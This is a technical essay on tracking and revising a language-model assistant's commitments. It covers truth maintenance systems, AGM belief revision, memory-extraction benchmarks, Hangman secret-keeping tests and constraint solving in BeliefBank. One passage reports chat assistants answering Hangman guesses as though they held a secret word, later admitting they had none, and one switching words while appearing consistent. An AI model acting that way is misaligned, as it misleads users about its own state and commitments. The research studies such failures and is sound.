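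### Defaults and contradictions

The second list in a justification lets the reasoner assume something until there is evidence against it. Let F be "There is evidence that the data set is large". The justification ({}, {F}, A) keeps A in as long as F is out. When F comes in, A goes out without anyone deleting anything.

Defaults can leave the labels undetermined. If the rules are "use library L unless we use M" and "use M unless we use L", there are two legal states, one for each library. After a change, Doyle's system looks for a legal state whose set of "in" nodes is close to the current one, but not necessarily the closest, because finding the closest can take too long. Some rules allow no legal state, such as one that labels a node "in" exactly when that node is "out".

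A separate procedure, dependency-directed backtracking, handles contradictions. Let G be "The client insists on library M", and suppose the project can use only one library. The reasoner records that D and G yield a contradiction. The backtracker, which never removes a premise, traces the contradiction to the defaults beneath it, picks one and defeats it by supplying a reason for something on its second list.

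This can fail in the example. Suppose the assistant holds A by default, C currently rests on A, and B, E and G are premises. A is the only default that the backtracker can find, so it adds a justification for F based on B and G. F comes in and A goes out. But C still has its justification from E, so C and D stay in and the contradiction remains. No defaults are left beneath the contradiction, so the backtracker leaves both library recommendations in place. The assistant has also given up A, and the only information it has about the data set is that the client wants a different library.

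Even when backtracking succeeds, the system holds only one set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer objected that this prevents the reasoner from comparing two plausible solutions side by side. If beliefs A and B conflict, for instance, the reasoner can work with only one of them at a time, even though conclusions that depend on just A or just B may be useful whichever belief turns out to be false.

### The same example in de Kleer's system

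Johan de Kleer, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had built programs to find faults in circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts the instrument readings. If a reading contradicts the prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind that prediction is false, which narrows the search to a few components. The program has to record which assumptions each prediction depends on and keep incompatible predictions available at once.

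His system therefore replaces "in" and "out" with a list of the circumstances in which a statement holds. He calls a set of assumptions an environment, and a node's label is a set of environments. Four conditions define a correct label:

- Soundness: the statement follows from each environment in the label.
- Consistency: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
- Completeness: any consistent environment from which the statement follows contains one of those in the label.
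- Minimality: no environment in the label contains another.

Suppose the assistant treats A, B and E as assumptions. Their labels are {{A}}, {{B}} and {{E}}. To compute a conclusion's label, the system takes each of its justifications and merges one environment from the label of each statement used, in every possible combination. It then discards environments that are inconsistent or larger than necessary. C follows from A or from E, so its label is {{A},{E}}. D follows from B and C together, so merging {B} with each of C's environments gives D the label {{A,B},{B,E}}.

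The reasoner can drop an assumption without changing any label. It queries the system with a smaller environment, and the system checks whether any environment in the node's label is a subset of the queried environment.

| Assumptions in force | Does C hold? | Does D hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | yes | yes |
| B, E | yes, from {E} | yes, from {B,E} |
| B | no | no |
| A, E | yes | no |

The first three rows reproduce the withdrawals in Doyle's system. The last row shows what would happen if the assistant dropped B instead, an answer that was available before any query. Circular reasons do no harm here either. If the reasoner adds the justification from D to C, the sets {A,B} and {B,E} are candidates for C's label, but the system discards them because C already has the smaller sets {A} and {E}.

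The system also handles the contradiction with the client's demand differently. The reasoner again declares that D and G conflict, but this time G is a fourth assumption. The system merges {G} with each of D's environments and gets {A,B,G} and {B,E,G}. The members of each set cannot all be true together, and de Kleer calls such sets nogoods. Any larger set that contains a nogood is also inconsistent, so of the 16 possible sets of these four assumptions, three are inconsistent and 13 remain usable.

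The largest consistent sets are {A,B,E}, {A,E,G} and {B,G}. In practical terms, the assistant can refuse the client's demand, give up its claim that the server has no graphics card, or give up both of its reasons for using a single machine. The maintenance system does not choose among these, which leaves the decision to the reasoner or a person. (A constraint solver could make the choice if somebody assigned a cost to giving up each assumption.)

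### The price of many contexts

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, but de Kleer considered his system practical with 1,000 assumptions because it never lists the contexts. A label holds only minimal environments, and a nogood excludes every larger set that contains it, so a nogood of two assumptions rules out a quarter of all environments, however many assumptions there are.

Labels can still grow quickly. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each premise rests on either of two assumptions of its own, the conclusion's label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. Doyle's system would store one current support for each node. De Kleer acknowledged that his design suits tasks that need all or many solutions, and that making it look for fewer takes extra work. An assistant usually needs one current set of recommendations, which favours Doyle's design, but de Kleer's is more useful for comparing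 plans under different budgets.

Permanent withdrawal is also harder than asking about a smaller environment. Suppose the assistant concludes that a small data set was never a good reason to use one machine, so the justification from A to C should be removed while A stays. If the justification is deleted directly, the system must recompute the label of everything downstream. If one of those conclusions was a contradiction, the system must also delete the nogoods that the contradiction produced and restore any larger nogoods they had made redundant, which may affect every label in the store.

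De Kleer's solution is for the reasoner to add an extra assumption, R, to the justification in advance, so that C follows from A and R together. C's label becomes {{A,R},{E}}. To withdraw the justification, the reasoner declares R contradictory, and C's label shrinks to {{E}}. The reasoner can't reverse this declaration, so it needs a new assumption to restore the justification.

### Rules for a rational change of mind

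Both systems specify a mechanism, but neither shows whether the resulting changes are reasonable. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) addressed that question in *On the logic of theory change*, which founded the now dominant theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials. Two of the three had previously studied changes to legal codes, where repealing one provision can force the repeal of others.

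The AGM model represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from it. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as the sentences a person is committed to believing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. On this reading, K is closer to a commitment store than to a description of anyone's mind, although it includes many commitments that nobody has stated.

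Writing Cn(X) for the logical consequences of X, the model has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences without removing anything, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would conflict with it. The main postulates for contraction and revision are:

| Postulate | Contraction: withdrawing p | Revision: accepting p |
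|---|---|---|
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a logical truth: if p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | p is in the result: p ∈ K ∗ p |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in: K ÷ p ⊆ K | Nothing comes in beyond what p and the old beliefs imply: K ∗ p ⊆ K + p |
| Consistency | No separate postulate | The result is consistent if p is consistent |

The Levi identity connects revision (∗) and contraction (÷): K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To accept p, a reasoner first withdraws its negation and then adds p. McBurney and Parsons required their debaters to follow the same order.

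Success is the most disputed postulate for revision because it always gives priority to the newest information. An assistant that applied it to everything users typed would accept the false claim that vaccines cause autism if a user made it. Logicians have proposed alternatives. In David Makinson's "screened revision", new information cannot displace a protected core of beliefs. In "credibility-limited revision", only statements from a specified credible set are accepted, and the rest leave existing beliefs unchanged. A ledger needs some rule of this kind to resist the yielding that Guo and colleagues measured.

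### Minimal change

An assistant could withdraw one recommendation by forgetting almost everything it had ever said and still satisfy both the success and inclusion postulates. The AGM model therefore also requires minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when necessary, and then as few as possible. Logic alone rarely determines which beliefs to give up.

In the software example, suppose the assistant's store consists of A, B, E and three rules: A implies C, E implies C, and B and C together imply D. To give up its commitment to D, the assistant can drop either B or the rule that derives D from B and C. It can also keep both and block C, which requires breaking the routes from both A and E. It can break each route by dropping either the premise or the rule, which makes four more options. The assistant therefore has six ways to give up D, each of which removes only what is necessary.

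Alchourrón and colleagues handle this with "partial meet contraction", which takes all the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps only what the selected subsets have in common. If the assistant considers the first two options equally good, it drops both B and the rule about library L. The paper's representation theorem shows that an operation is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies six basic postulates.

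The theorem does not identify the best subsets. Gärdenfors proposed choosing them with an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, in which a belief ranks higher the more useful it is in inquiry. For example, a person should normally give up a single observation before a law of nature. Removing the fewest sentences would mean dropping only B or only the rule about library L. But if the server's specification sheet is reliable and the assistant had guessed the size of the data set and the budget, dropping both A and E is more sensible.

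One of the six postulates, Recovery, requires that withdrawing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the withdrawal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, because the original beliefs included "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having had a son. Minimal change preserves this conditional even when the reader no longer believes that she had a son.

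A belief base avoids the problem because it lists only the beliefs a person holds in their own right, without their consequences. If the base contains just the beliefs about the son and the daughter, the reader drops both on discovering that the book is a novel, and later learning that there was a child restores neither. A commitment ledger is a base in this sense, since it stores what the model stated and leaves out everything that follows from those statements.

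### New information and a changed world

All this concerns a reasoner that learns more about an unchanging world. Katsuno and Mendelzon reserve the word "revision" for that case in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter in a volume edited by Gärdenfors. They use "update" for changing a knowledge base to match a world that has changed, as when an employer raises Joe's salary by 5 percent. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe updates.

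The AGM postulate called Vacuity can give the wrong result when new information reports a change in the world. It requires a reasoner simply to add new information that does not contradict what it believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If somebody tells you that there is a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. You should not conclude this if they tell you that they have just put a book on the table, because the magazine may have been there all along. "There is a book" does not contradict what you know, so Vacuity yields "no magazine" in both cases, which is a mistake in the second.

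Katsuno and Mendelzon suggest attaching a time to each sentence. The original information then becomes "a book or a magazine, but not both, at time 1". Learning that the book was there at time 1 rules out a magazine at time 1, but learning that the book was there at time 2 doesn't.

The distinction also affects how an assistant should describe its own past advice. Suppose that on Monday it recommends library L because the server has no graphics card, and on Thursday it learns that the server has one. If a technician installed the card on Wednesday, Monday's entry was correct but is now out of date. If the card was there all along, the recommendation rested on a false premise. The assistant should stop relying on the premise that the server has no graphics card in either case, but it owes the user a correction of Monday's statement only in the second. To tell these cases apart, the ledger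 has to record the period each statement is about as well as the date of the entry.

### Keeping reasons or keeping beliefs

Doyle's system and the AGM model are standard examples of two approaches to deciding which beliefs to keep. Doyle's system represents the foundations approach, in which a reasoner should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. The AGM model represents the coherence approach, in which a reasoner may keep any belief that fits with its others, regardless of the belief's origin, and should keep as many as it can.

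After the assistant withdraws A and E, the foundations approach removes C and D. A coherence approach that treats C and D as beliefs in their own right would keep them, because nothing left in the store contradicts them. The assistant would still advise the user to use one machine, but could give her no reason if she asked why.

Two stores can contain the same beliefs and still change differently in response to the same information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob infers the second from the first and from a belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith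 to vote for it and Bob expects her not to, a difference that no one could have predicted from a list of their conclusions.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors argued against tracking reasons. Experiments show that people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs and often keep a belief after its original evidence has collapsed. Doyle replied that a computer system can be useful without reasoning as people do, and that people may prefer one that does better than they would on their own. That reply suits a commitment ledger because a ledger is meant to supply something the raw model lacks.

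Harman also held that people are entitled to keep a belief until they have a special reason to give it up. Doyle answered that his system can express this principle as a default. For a belief α, the justification ({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α) keeps α in until someone disputes it. If C had such a justification, it would survive the loss of A and E. A designer could therefore protect only some kinds of entry this way.

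Gärdenfors mainly objected that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought the benefit was small, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He also argued that an entrenchment ordering already contains much of the information that reasons provide. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they give up the first belief, the ordering determines whether they also give up the second, so it shows whether the rain was their reason for believing that Oscar was wearing his hat.

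Gärdenfors had asserted that keeping track of the reasons for beliefs takes a lot of computation, but he did not compare it with his own approach. Doyle answered with estimates of running time. If no justification depends on the absence of a belief, the running time of his system grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If some justifications do, it can grow exponentially. But Gärdenfors's approach, which revises beliefs by a fixed entrenchment ordering, can also take exponential time. If the ordering really contains all the information in the reasons, it must also change whenever they do, which should take about as much computation as updating the reasons themselves. Doyle was defending his own system and had no precise figure for the time needed to update an ordering, but his argument still shifts the burden of proof to Gärdenfors.

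Doyle also found that the two approaches differ less than their supporters thought. His system looks for the smallest change that the current reasons allow, so it is conservative too. In practice, the approaches differ in how they treat beliefs that have lost their recorded reasons, and the better policy depends on how complete the records are. If the assistant also preferred a single machine because it would be easier to maintain, but never recorded this, the foundations approach would discard a recommendation that still had a good reason.

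### What these systems take for granted

Classical systems could rely on complete records because programmers designed the reasoner to carry out each inference as a definite step and report it in a fixed form. A language model that recommends library L in a paragraph of prose does not automatically list the statements it used. Software has to extract a justification from the text or prompt the model for one, and if that justification is wrong, the maintenance system will propagate the error.

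The statements also have to be formal enough for the system to recognize when one is repeated. De Kleer stresses that the reasoner must attach the same statement to the same node every time, or his system loses many of its advantages. A program that writes every equation in a standard form can do this. An assistant might write "use one machine" on Monday and "don't bother with a cluster" on Tuesday. If those become two nodes, withdrawing the reasons for one will leave the other in place.

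Detecting contradictions is also hard. Doyle's and de Kleer's systems depend on the reasoner to report them, while the AGM model assumes perfect reasoning that finds them all. Even in propositional logic, checking a set of sentences for consistency can take time that grows exponentially with their length, and for somewhat richer languages no program can do it in every case.

The last requirement is a reasoner that acts on the labels. Programmers wrote classical reasoners to check the current beliefs before each step. Designers of modern agent memories have borrowed the justifications and the labels, but a language model receives a label as more text in its context and may not act on it, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B in the workplace test by Wei and colleagues.

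## Recording a commitment: from conversation to ledger entry

Before anyone can check or withdraw a language model's statements, software must turn its prose into entries. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into forming candidate entries from a conversation and merging them into the store, for example by combining duplicates or resolving conflicts. Many current systems use a language model for both. Its mistakes matter because later steps mostly work from the entries rather than the conversation.

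### One utterance, four entries

Suppose that on Monday 5 October 2026 the assistant tells the student: "You said the job requires statistics, so I'd take the evening course. If it's full, the online version would do. I'll send you the reading list on Thursday."

The software first splits this into separate statements, because the student may later accept one and dispute another. It then classifies each statement by what the assistant was doing. Here the assistant repeats something the student said, recommends a course, recommends another if the evening course is full, and makes a promise. Finally, the software replaces words such as "you", "it" and "Thursday", which nobody can interpret outside the conversation.

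| The assistant's words | Recorded badly | What goes wrong | Recorded well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You said the job requires statistics" | The assistant states that the job requires statistics | The assistant vouches for a claim that it only repeated | The student stated on 5 October that the job requires statistics |
| "so I'd take the evening course" | The user is interested in an evening course | Advice becomes a fact about the student, so Tuesday's assistant has no earlier advice to contradict | The assistant recommends that the student take the evening statistics course, because the job requires statistics |
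| "If it's full, the online version would do" | The assistant recommends the online version | The ledger shows two competing recommendations, which the assistant never made | The assistant recommends the online version if the evening course is full |
| "I'll send you the reading list on Thursday" | Will send reading list Thursday | Three weeks later, nobody knows which Thursday, or who can release the assistant from the promise | The assistant promised the student that it would send her the reading list on 8 October 2026 |

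*JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recent memory system, instructs the extracting model to record one independent fact, event or preference per entry, with an explicit subject. The model should work out references from the surrounding conversation, keep exact names, dates and values, separate completed events from plans, and infer nothing that the text does not support. The entries average fewer than 20 tokens, and each links back to its source conversation. An entry has five fields: subject, fact, date of the event, status and kind. The subject is the person or thing the fact is about, so no field records who made the statement or the reasons behind it.

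The software must also compare a new statement with the ledger's existing entries. If the assistant has only reworded an old recommendation, the software doesn't need to add a second entry. If the assistant has added a condition, the software needs to update the old entry. If the assistant has contradicted itself, the software can reject the new entry or ask the assistant to withdraw the old one first.

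### The update procedure in a debating platform

The debating platform that Robinson and colleagues built keeps a commitment store for each debater and updates it after every turn. A model first gives each sentence exactly one of the six move labels, with the two preceding turns as context. The context matters because the same words can be different moves. "The job requires statistics" counts as "since" if the opponent has just asked why, and as "claim" otherwise. The software then goes through the sentences in order. Each kind of update has its own call to a language model, which receives a fixed instruction and the current contents of the store:

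- For a claim or a supporting reason, the model answers whether it is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments. If so, the software discards it. Otherwise it adds the new commitment.
- For a concession, one call asks whether the speaker has accepted any of the opponent's commitments. Another asks whether the speaker has accepted the opponent's opening claim, which would end the debate.
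- For a retraction, one call asks whether the speaker has withdrawn their own opening claim, which would also end the debate. Another asks whether they have withdrawn any commitment at all. If they have, a follow-up call lists the withdrawn statements and the software removes them.

Separate calls let a developer test each rule by itself and find out which one fails. The redundancy check looks like the weakest. Robinson and colleagues describe it as testing whether the store already entails the new proposition, but the prompt tests for similarity instead. If the store contains "The student should take the evening course", the software is right to discard "She ought to enrol in the evening class" as a duplicate. "She should take the evening course if her employer pays" is also similar, but discarding it loses a condition.

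A reversal such as "The student should not take the evening course" poses a worse problem, because it shares almost every word with the existing entry. If the model judges the two similar, the reversal is never stored. If it judges them different, the software adds the new statement beside the old one, because the published procedure doesn't check for contradictions. To catch reversals, a ledger would need a model call that distinguishes at least four cases: the statement repeats an entry, amends one, contradicts one or is new.

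The labels are another source of error. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 sentences, ten for each of six labels, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium averaged between 0.60 and 0.62 across the labels. Much of the confusion was between "why" and "question", which does little harm here because neither move changes the store. But when the researchers removed both labels, GPT-4o still scored only 0.74 to 0.76 on the other four, all of which change the store. The test is small, and because the models are old, current ones may well do better. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the updates themselves.

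Another problem is that each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may admit defeat more readily than others. This may partly explain the models' weaker results under the formal rules. An assistant set up the same way would decide for itself whether it had reversed its advice. Having a different model keep the record seems safer, although two models can share the same blind spots.

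### Whose statements get stored

A debating platform has to store what both sides say. Developers usually design assistant memory to store information about the user, and some of their systems leave out much of what the assistant said.

JustMem builds its entries from the user's messages alone. Its developers tested it on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Of those questions, 56 ask about something the assistant said. JustMem answered 18 of the 56 correctly using only its entries. When it also followed the entries' links back to the original conversations, it answered 53 correctly. It missed the other three because it fetched the wrong conversation.

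If the student asked what Monday's recommendation had been, the system could probably find it. But the recommendation would exist only as a passage in a log, so the software could not mark it as withdrawn, and a program checking Tuesday's advice against the ledger entries would have no entry for Monday's.

Other systems vary widely. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, ran several of them on the same benchmark. They used GPT-4.1-mini wherever a system needed a language model to write its memory, and GPT-5-mini to answer the questions. Threader, in the last row, is their own system and stores the conversation unedited. The percentages of correct answers about a single past session were:

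| Memory system | Questions about what the user said | Questions about what the assistant said |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 81 | 43 |
| EverMemOS | 96 | 80 |
| MemU | 87 | 82 |
| MemOS | 83 | 89 |
| A-Mem | 89 | 98 |
| Threader | 99 | 98 |

Mem0, which extracts the facts it rates as important from each exchange, had by far the largest gap, and the gap was similar when the smaller GPT-5-nano answered the questions (80 against 46 percent). A-Mem, which turns each interaction into a note that includes its content, did better on the assistant's statements than on the user's. Forgetting the assistant's side therefore results from design choices that a developer can change. These scores don't measure whether a system mislabels what it keeps, as the two personal agents in the earlier audit did when they stored unacknowledged proposals as confirmed.

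### What rewriting loses

Even a system that tries to record everything can lose statements when a model condenses a long conversation. Cai and colleagues tested this by taking the chat histories for 60 LongMemEval questions and joining neighbouring sessions in groups of two, four and eight. This increased the average session length from about 2,300 tokens to 20,000 without changing the total content. Mem0 and MemU both write their entries one session at a time, so the writing model had to condense more at once when sessions were longer.

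Both systems then stored less. One question asks how many days a user spent on camping trips in the United States that year. The answer is eight, because the user mentioned three days at Big Sur and five at Yellowstone. Mem0's results for this history were:

| Sessions joined together | Entries stored | Words stored | Trips recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 13,536 | Both |
| Two | 97 | 7,975 | Both |
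| Four | 59 | 5,584 | Big Sur only |
| Eight | 28 | 2,202 | Big Sur only |

When eight sessions were joined, MemU kept only the Yellowstone trip. An assistant relying on Mem0's entries would answer three days and one relying on MemU's would answer five, though each would be consistent with its own record.

The losses were also erratic. Another user mentioned buying a meat smoker. Mem0 recorded the purchase from the original sessions, missed it when the researchers joined the sessions in pairs, recorded it again in groups of four and missed it in groups of eight. MemU missed it in the original sessions and in pairs, then recorded it in groups of four. Cai and colleagues conclude that a fact's survival depends partly on what surrounds it, and point to the known tendency of language models to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

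The researchers selected the camping and smoker histories as illustrations, but when they inspected the entries for the whole set by hand, they found that a substantial share of the evidence was partly or completely missing. A stronger writing model might lose less. The erratic losses are arguably worse for a ledger than the shrinkage, because an operator can't tell a commitment the software failed to record from one the assistant never made.

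Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. To process 100,000 tokens of conversation, Mem0 fed its writing model 231,000 tokens and A-Mem fed its own 2.1 million. Cai and colleagues avoid this in Threader by keeping the original text. A small classifier labels each turn as continuing the current topic or starting a new one, and the system later searches the resulting segments. With GPT-5-mini answering, Threader got 91 percent of all LongMemEval questions right. EverMemOS, the best of the systems that write their own entries, got 85 percent, and Mem0 got 57 percent.

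Unedited text also has a weakness, because nothing is interpreted until someone asks a question. On questions about user preferences, Threader scored only 63 percent with GPT-5-nano, while MemOS scored 100. An unedited transcript also doesn't mark which statements still stand, as the test with the sales pitches showed. A ledger can combine the two approaches by storing short entries, marking whether each still stands, and linking each to the exact passage it came from. Writing the entries after every reply, rather than at the end of a long session, also leaves the model much less to condense at a time.

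### Commitments that never appear in the transcript

Extraction cannot recover what the model never wrote in the conversation. In Hangman, one player, the host, thinks of a secret word and the other guesses its letters. When a model hosts, it publicly commits to one word, but the word does not appear in the conversation. Even if the model chose the word while reasoning before its reply, ordinary chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn.

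Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model restricted to the public conversation can't stay faithful to such a secret while the conversation leaves more than one answer possible. Suppose the host may choose only "cat" or "cot", the conversation so far shows the pattern c_t, and the player asks whether there is an A. The host must always say yes if it chose "cat" and always say no if it chose "cot". But a model restricted to the conversation gets the same input in both cases, so its probability of saying yes can't be 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

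The argument assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that picked "cat" in every game could work out its choice again each turn and remain consistent without storing anything. A model that varies its choices can remain consistent only if the choice is somewhere in its input.

To measure how often models keep to one word, Baldelli and colleagues wrote a program that invites the model to host a word-guessing game and then guesses letters. After four turns, the program copies the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, it asks the model to reveal the word. In each of the other five, it asks whether the word was a particular candidate. The candidates are the revealed word and four others that also fit the letters so far. The model passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the other four. It also fails if it gave the word away earlier.

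The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model and set-up. In the set-ups with private notes, the model had a short text that the player could not see, and the software put it back into the context at every turn. The percentages of games passed were:

| What the model had | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
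| Mem0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes, updated as a fixed step each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |

Three other memory systems (A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) also failed most games, with scores between 0 and 14 percent. The stored entries show why. In one game, Mem0 recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter H and had asked for six lives, but not the secret word. By contrast, a private note from another game included the secret word, "planet", along with the letters guessed and the lives remaining. Such notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

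In the two rows for private notes, Qwen3 32B passed 12 percent of games when the timing of notes was left to the model, and 92 percent when the software made it update its notes every turn. The software should therefore always carry out the recording step, rather than leave it to a tool that the model may not call.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested a more practical task, in which a medical student questions a simulated patient whose condition the model must choose and keep hidden. With notes updated every turn, GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 26 to 96 percent. Qwen3 32B's rose only from 12 to 18 percent, largely because it tended to reveal the condition, so storing the condition evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep it hidden.

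In November 2025 the researchers informally tried Hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three answered a guess as though they had a secret word, then admitted when pressed that they did not. Gemini's summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY", but when the player asked about the letter A, it answered that there was none, because by then it was using "JUNGLE". The companies have since released newer models, and a few games are weak evidence about current products. But the Gemini game shows that a conversation can look consistent to the player even when the model has switched words.

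The same problem can arise in negotiation, where an assistant might settle on a lowest acceptable price that it must not disclose. A ledger could record the price if the model writes the entry as soon as it decides. The entry would need an extra field specifying who may read it.

### Showing a person the conflicts

If a new entry conflicts with existing ones, the software can decide what to do or leave the decision to a person. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues noted in *Semantic Commit* (2025) that the coding assistant Claude Code added a user's new instruction to the end of its memory file without checking for conflicts. Their tool, SemanticCommit, checks for them first. They designed it for lists of a user's wishes and project rules, but the same procedure would work for an assistant's commitments.

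The tool builds a graph that links entries mentioning the same people, things or ideas. When the user proposes a new entry, a ranking method selects the old entries most closely connected to it. GPT-4o then classifies each old entry as a direct conflict, an ambiguous conflict or no conflict. The interface marks direct conflicts in red and ambiguous ones in pink, and gives a reason for each. The user can ask the tool to check for conflicts only, or to propose changes as well. The user can then edit, delete or restore individual entries.

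The ambiguous category exists because people often disagree about what counts as a conflict. Suppose the rules for a computer game include a ship's warp drive that suddenly reaches "a very high speed", and the designer adds that no material can travel faster than light. The two conflict only if "very high" means faster than light. Recognizing other conflicts requires outside knowledge. When a student added to a list about her finances that she was excited about cryptocurrency, the tool flagged her admiration for the investor Warren Buffett, who has called cryptocurrency "rat poison squared".

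Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the detector on four lists of 30 to 65 entries, with 78 prepared changes. It found 1.6 times as many true conflicts as a simpler method that gave GPT-4o the whole list at once, but the share of its warnings that were correct was lower by about the same factor. The researchers chose this tradeoff because users in pilot studies had regarded a missed conflict as catastrophic but could dismiss a false alarm at a glance.

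Twelve people then used both SemanticCommit and ChatGPT Canvas, a document editor with a chat assistant, to fit new information into lists of 30 entries. With SemanticCommit, half of them always checked for conflicts before changing anything. Nine said it gave them more control. Participants made more edits with it (5.8 per task on average, against 3.5) and took longer (5 minutes 41 seconds against 4 minutes 7 seconds), but did not report a significantly higher workload.

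The study did not measure whether the finished lists contained fewer contradictions, so it is better evidence about how people work than about the quality of the result. Its most worrying finding is that participants often did not check for conflicts the tool might have missed. In 18 cases Canvas failed to detect any conflicts, and in nine of them the participant accepted the result without looking further. With SemanticCommit, five of the 12 participants skipped parts of the list that the tool had not flagged, so any conflict it missed there would have stayed in the list.

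## Detecting and repairing contradictions with a constraint solver

A person can settle a few conflicts between ledger entries by reading them, but this is impractical with thousands of entries because fixing one conflict can create others elsewhere. A constraint solver can instead search for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. It needs rules about which statements are compatible, and weights for how much each rule and statement matters.

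In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) connected such a solver to a lasting memory of a language model's answers, and believed they were the first to do so. They wanted to prevent contradictions like those of one question-answering model, which answered that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue, then that plants produce oxygen, and then that the gas plants produce is green.

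### Answers, rules and penalties

Each entry in BeliefBank has a sentence, a label and a weight. For example, ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) records that the model answered yes to this statement with a confidence of 0.9. Kassner and colleagues call the entry a belief, but it records only the model's answer, so it is also a commitment.

A constraint links two sentences and has its own weight. "If X is a dog, then X has a tail" might carry a penalty of 0.8, which the system incurs if it accepts that an animal is a dog but rejects that it has a tail. A pair of constraints expresses mutual exclusion, as in "If X is a bird, then X is not a fish" and "If X is a fish, then X is not a bird."

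The measure of inconsistency, τ, is the number of violated constraints divided by the number of applicable ones. A constraint applies when the system accepts its condition, and the system violates it by also rejecting its conclusion. Suppose the system accepts that a swallow is a bird, and four constraints require birds to have wings, have feathers, lay eggs and not be fish. If the system rejects only the claim that a swallow has feathers, τ is 1/4 and consistency, defined as 1 − τ, is 75 percent. Constraints whose conditions the system rejects don't count, so it can keep τ low by accepting very little, much as an assistant can avoid contradictions by abstaining.

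### Finding the cheapest repair

The solver has to reduce constraint violations without overruling the model's answers unnecessarily. BeliefBank therefore treats each answer as a constraint too, with a penalty for overruling it that depends on the model's confidence. Finding the true-or-false labels that minimize the total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem.

Suppose the model says that a swallow is a bird (0.9) and also that it is a fish (0.6), and that accepting both costs 1.0. There are four possible outcomes:

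| A swallow is a bird | A swallow is a fish | What the solver pays for | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Breaking the exclusion | 1.0 |
| true | false | Overruling "fish" | 0.6 |
| false | true | Overruling "bird" | 0.9 |
| false | false | Overruling both | 1.5 |

The second row has the lowest penalty, so the solver keeps "bird" and drops "fish". This is a form of minimal change in which the solver chooses what to give up by comparing numerical penalties.

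The same arithmetic can overturn a correct answer. Suppose the model's answer that a rat is not a cat has a weight of 0.9. The model also has very high confidence that rats catch mice, have tails and have fur. Three weak rules each treat one of these traits as a sign of being a cat, and breaking a rule adds a penalty of 0.4. Keeping the correct answer breaks all three rules, for a total penalty of 1.2, while reversing it adds a penalty of only 0.9, so the solver changes the answer to say that a rat is a cat. With only two such rules, the penalty for keeping the correct answer would have been 0.8, and the solver would have left it unchanged.

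Kassner and colleagues report this error, although their system also had a strong constraint that a rat is not a feline. If rules ran only from "dog" to "has a tail", the solver could often resolve a conflict by marking "is a dog" as false. The weak backward rules, from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail, increase the penalty for doing so. However, the solver adds up the penalties as if each rule were independent evidence. Tails and fur usually occur together, so it counts nearly the same evidence twice.

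### What the solver did for BeliefBank

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 true or false statements about 85 animals and plants. They took 2,612 constraints from ConceptNet and WordNet, two public databases of everyday facts and word meanings, and checked the ConceptNet constraints by hand. The language model was Macaw, which is very small by current standards. It answered the questions in ten batches, and after each batch the solver checked all the answers so far.

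They also tried reminding the model of its earlier answers. Before each question, the software put three stored entries about the same animal or plant into the context. The raw model said that swallows have gills, for instance, but answered correctly when the software reminded it that a swallow is not a fish. The final results, in percent, were:

| Version | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 69.3 | 72.5 |
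| Random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| The most relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
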